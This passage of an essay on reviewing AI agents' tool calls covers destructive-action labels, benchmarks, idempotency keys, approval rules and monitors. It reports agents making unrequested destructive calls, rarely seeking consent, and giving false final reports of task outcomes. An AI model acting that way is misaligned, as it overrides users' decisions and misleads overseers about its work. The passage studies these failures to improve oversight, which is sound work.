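Deciding which writes are destructive required judgment. Two people and two language models labelled the functions separately, and all four agreed on only 38 of the 49 writes. The models counted overwriting a file's contents as destructive but not removing an empty folder, while the people did the opposite. Kovalenko and Redchych counted a function as destructive if any of the four had labelled it that way, which gave 24 destructive functions.

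Whether a tool is labeled "destructive" therefore depends partly on who writes the label. A review record can instead describe the change itself. A reviewer who reads "overwrites the contents of `budget.txt`, no earlier version kept" can decide how serious that is without agreeing on what "destructive" means.

### Labels that models ignore

Kovalenko and Redchych then added the effects to the tools' descriptions as MCP-style hints and gave the descriptions to eight language models. The hints made no measurable difference to task success. Unrequested destructive calls, which the hints should have reduced, fell slightly for three models and rose for five.

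None of the models was told to use the hints, so the result doesn't show that hints would fail if a model had a rule such as "ask before using a destructive tool". It does suggest that adding hints alone isn't enough to improve behavior.

The models also rarely asked for permission on their own. In another version of the test, a scripted user answered the models' questions, and 712 conversations had a task that needed at least one destructive call. The best model completed only six of these with the user's agreement to every such call. Most of its questions were about missing details. A company therefore shouldn't let the agent decide when a reviewer needs to see something. The program that sends the agent's calls can make that decision by a fixed rule.

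Training changes behavior more than labels do, at least for small models. Kovalenko and Redchych earlier built EffectWorld, a simulated office in which every tool declares its effect, whether it is idempotent, and its footprint, meaning the resources it reads and writes. The footprint of a tool that moves a meeting is `event:{event_id}`. If the identifier isn't known yet, the footprint becomes `event:*`, meaning any event. A review record could use the same notation to show which resources a call might read or write.

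Because the declarations are precise, a program can check an agent's behavior without human judgment. It replays the agent's calls and tests whether each destructive call followed a confirmed proposal and whether the agent read the relevant data before changing it. After training on EffectWorld examples, the small model Qwen3-4B completed 99% of familiar kinds of tasks, up from 53%.

The habit of asking for confirmation carried over less well to new tools. The model lost much of it because it had learned to associate asking with particular tool names. Putting the effect labels in the new tools' descriptions helped only a little.

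### Guarantees that work without being read

Wang's benchmark, AFT-Bench, tests a different approach, in which the interface itself makes some mistakes impossible or harmless. When the reply to a charge gets lost, as in the earlier examples, the safe next step is different in each case:

*Charge went through: {stop}*

*Charge did not go through: {send again}*

These two sets have no step in common. A status page would show the program which case it is in, whereas an idempotency key on the original request changes the sets themselves:

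*Charge went through: {stop, send again with the same key}*

*Charge did not go through: {send again with the same key}*

Now one step is safe in both cases, and the program can take it without knowing what happened.

Interfaces with such rules also reduced unsafe commits by 50.0 percentage points (95% interval 30.6 to 68.1), in addition to the 56.9-point drop in duplicates mentioned earlier. An unsafe commit is a change that the server should have refused, for example because the data had changed or someone had withdrawn the agent's permission. These stronger interfaces checked for such conditions just as each change was being written, and harmlessly refused many of the unsafe ones.

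Information that an agent has to interpret also helped, but its effect varied more between models. When agents could check the real outcome of a task, their rate of false final reports fell by 27.8 points on average. The drop was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already avoided such false claims. By contrast, letting an agent resume an interrupted call raised recovery by 100 points for all three models Wang tested.

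The benefit of built-in rules also depends partly on the model, since GPT-5.6 Sol gained less than the others from the protection against duplicates. These results can't be compared directly with those for hints, because the tasks and models were different. AFT-Bench and CAREFUL-Bench both tested models that make calls, not human reviewers, who might ignore a label that a model uses or use one that a model ignores.

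Some entries in a review record could become conditions in the request. With two invented arguments, the seat request might be:

```
POST /v1/subscriptions/sub_8d1q
Idempotency-Key: 61fe-02aa

{"item": "it_44c", "quantity": 50,
 "if_current_quantity": 5,
 "max_charge_today": 450}
```

A server that supported these arguments would refuse the request if a colleague had already added seats, or if today's charge exceeded $450. The reviewer wouldn't have to check the seat count or the charge again before the call.

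But the server would still sell the firm 50 seats when Ana wanted 10, though only once and at the approved price. Conditions can keep a call within what the reviewer approved, but someone still has to decide whether the approved call is what the user wanted.

### Is a full record too long to read?

A nine-line record takes time to review, and most requests don't warrant that time. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took about twice as long with the consequence screen as with the short description, and rated the work more demanding. Reviewing all 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot would take one person 6.6 hours with the consequence screen, at 33.2 seconds each, and still take 3.3 hours with the short description.

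Reviewers also seem to become less strict with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked developers who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Averaging over individual reviewers gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.5% to 36.6%. Some of this change could be reasonable if the agents' code improved, but fatigue could also produce the same pattern.

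Prompting for everything that might be dangerous would add many unnecessary interruptions. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every application asked for approval before using any tool that the tool's developer hadn't labelled as safe. The share of application and destructive tool pairs with no enforced approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But for harmless tools that their scan had flagged as possibly destructive, the share of pairs that interrupt the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

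The objection is a good reason not to show every reviewer every record in full, but the records are still useful because a program can read them much faster than a person and use them to decide which calls need human review. For instance, Ana's firm could let a call through without review if a program has measured that it costs nothing, notifies nobody, leaves access unchanged and stays reversible for a week.

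People who aren't programmers could write such rules if the rules describe consequences instead of endpoints. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies rules of this kind, organised around spending, sending, deleting and access to private information. A rule such as "ask me before spending more than $100 a month" would have stopped the seat request, regardless of the vendor or its API.

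When a call does need a person, the prompt can start with the few facts that are likely to change the decision:

> Ana asked for seats for the new starters. This request buys 45 seats for $450 today and $900 more each month. Up to 45 people gain access to every shared design. There is no refund for June.

That is short enough to read before clicking, and the full record can sit behind a link for anyone who doubts a figure.

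Unknown entries are the hardest to shorten. Hiding them makes the prompt look more certain than it is, but blocking every call that has one stops useful work. Hossain and colleagues tested their own monitoring program, which automatically blocked both detected violations and cases with missing evidence. With complete action records, one agent's unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while the harmless tasks it completed fell only from 104 to 100. When some of the records were missing, it completed just 76.7% of the harmless tasks.

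They suggest sending the uncertain cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. That statement has to be specific to help. Almost every call could have some unknown effect in another company's systems, so reviewers would soon ignore a standing line such as "other effects unknown". With a note such as "The seller hasn't said whether it emails the 45 new users", the reviewer knows what to ask and whom to ask.
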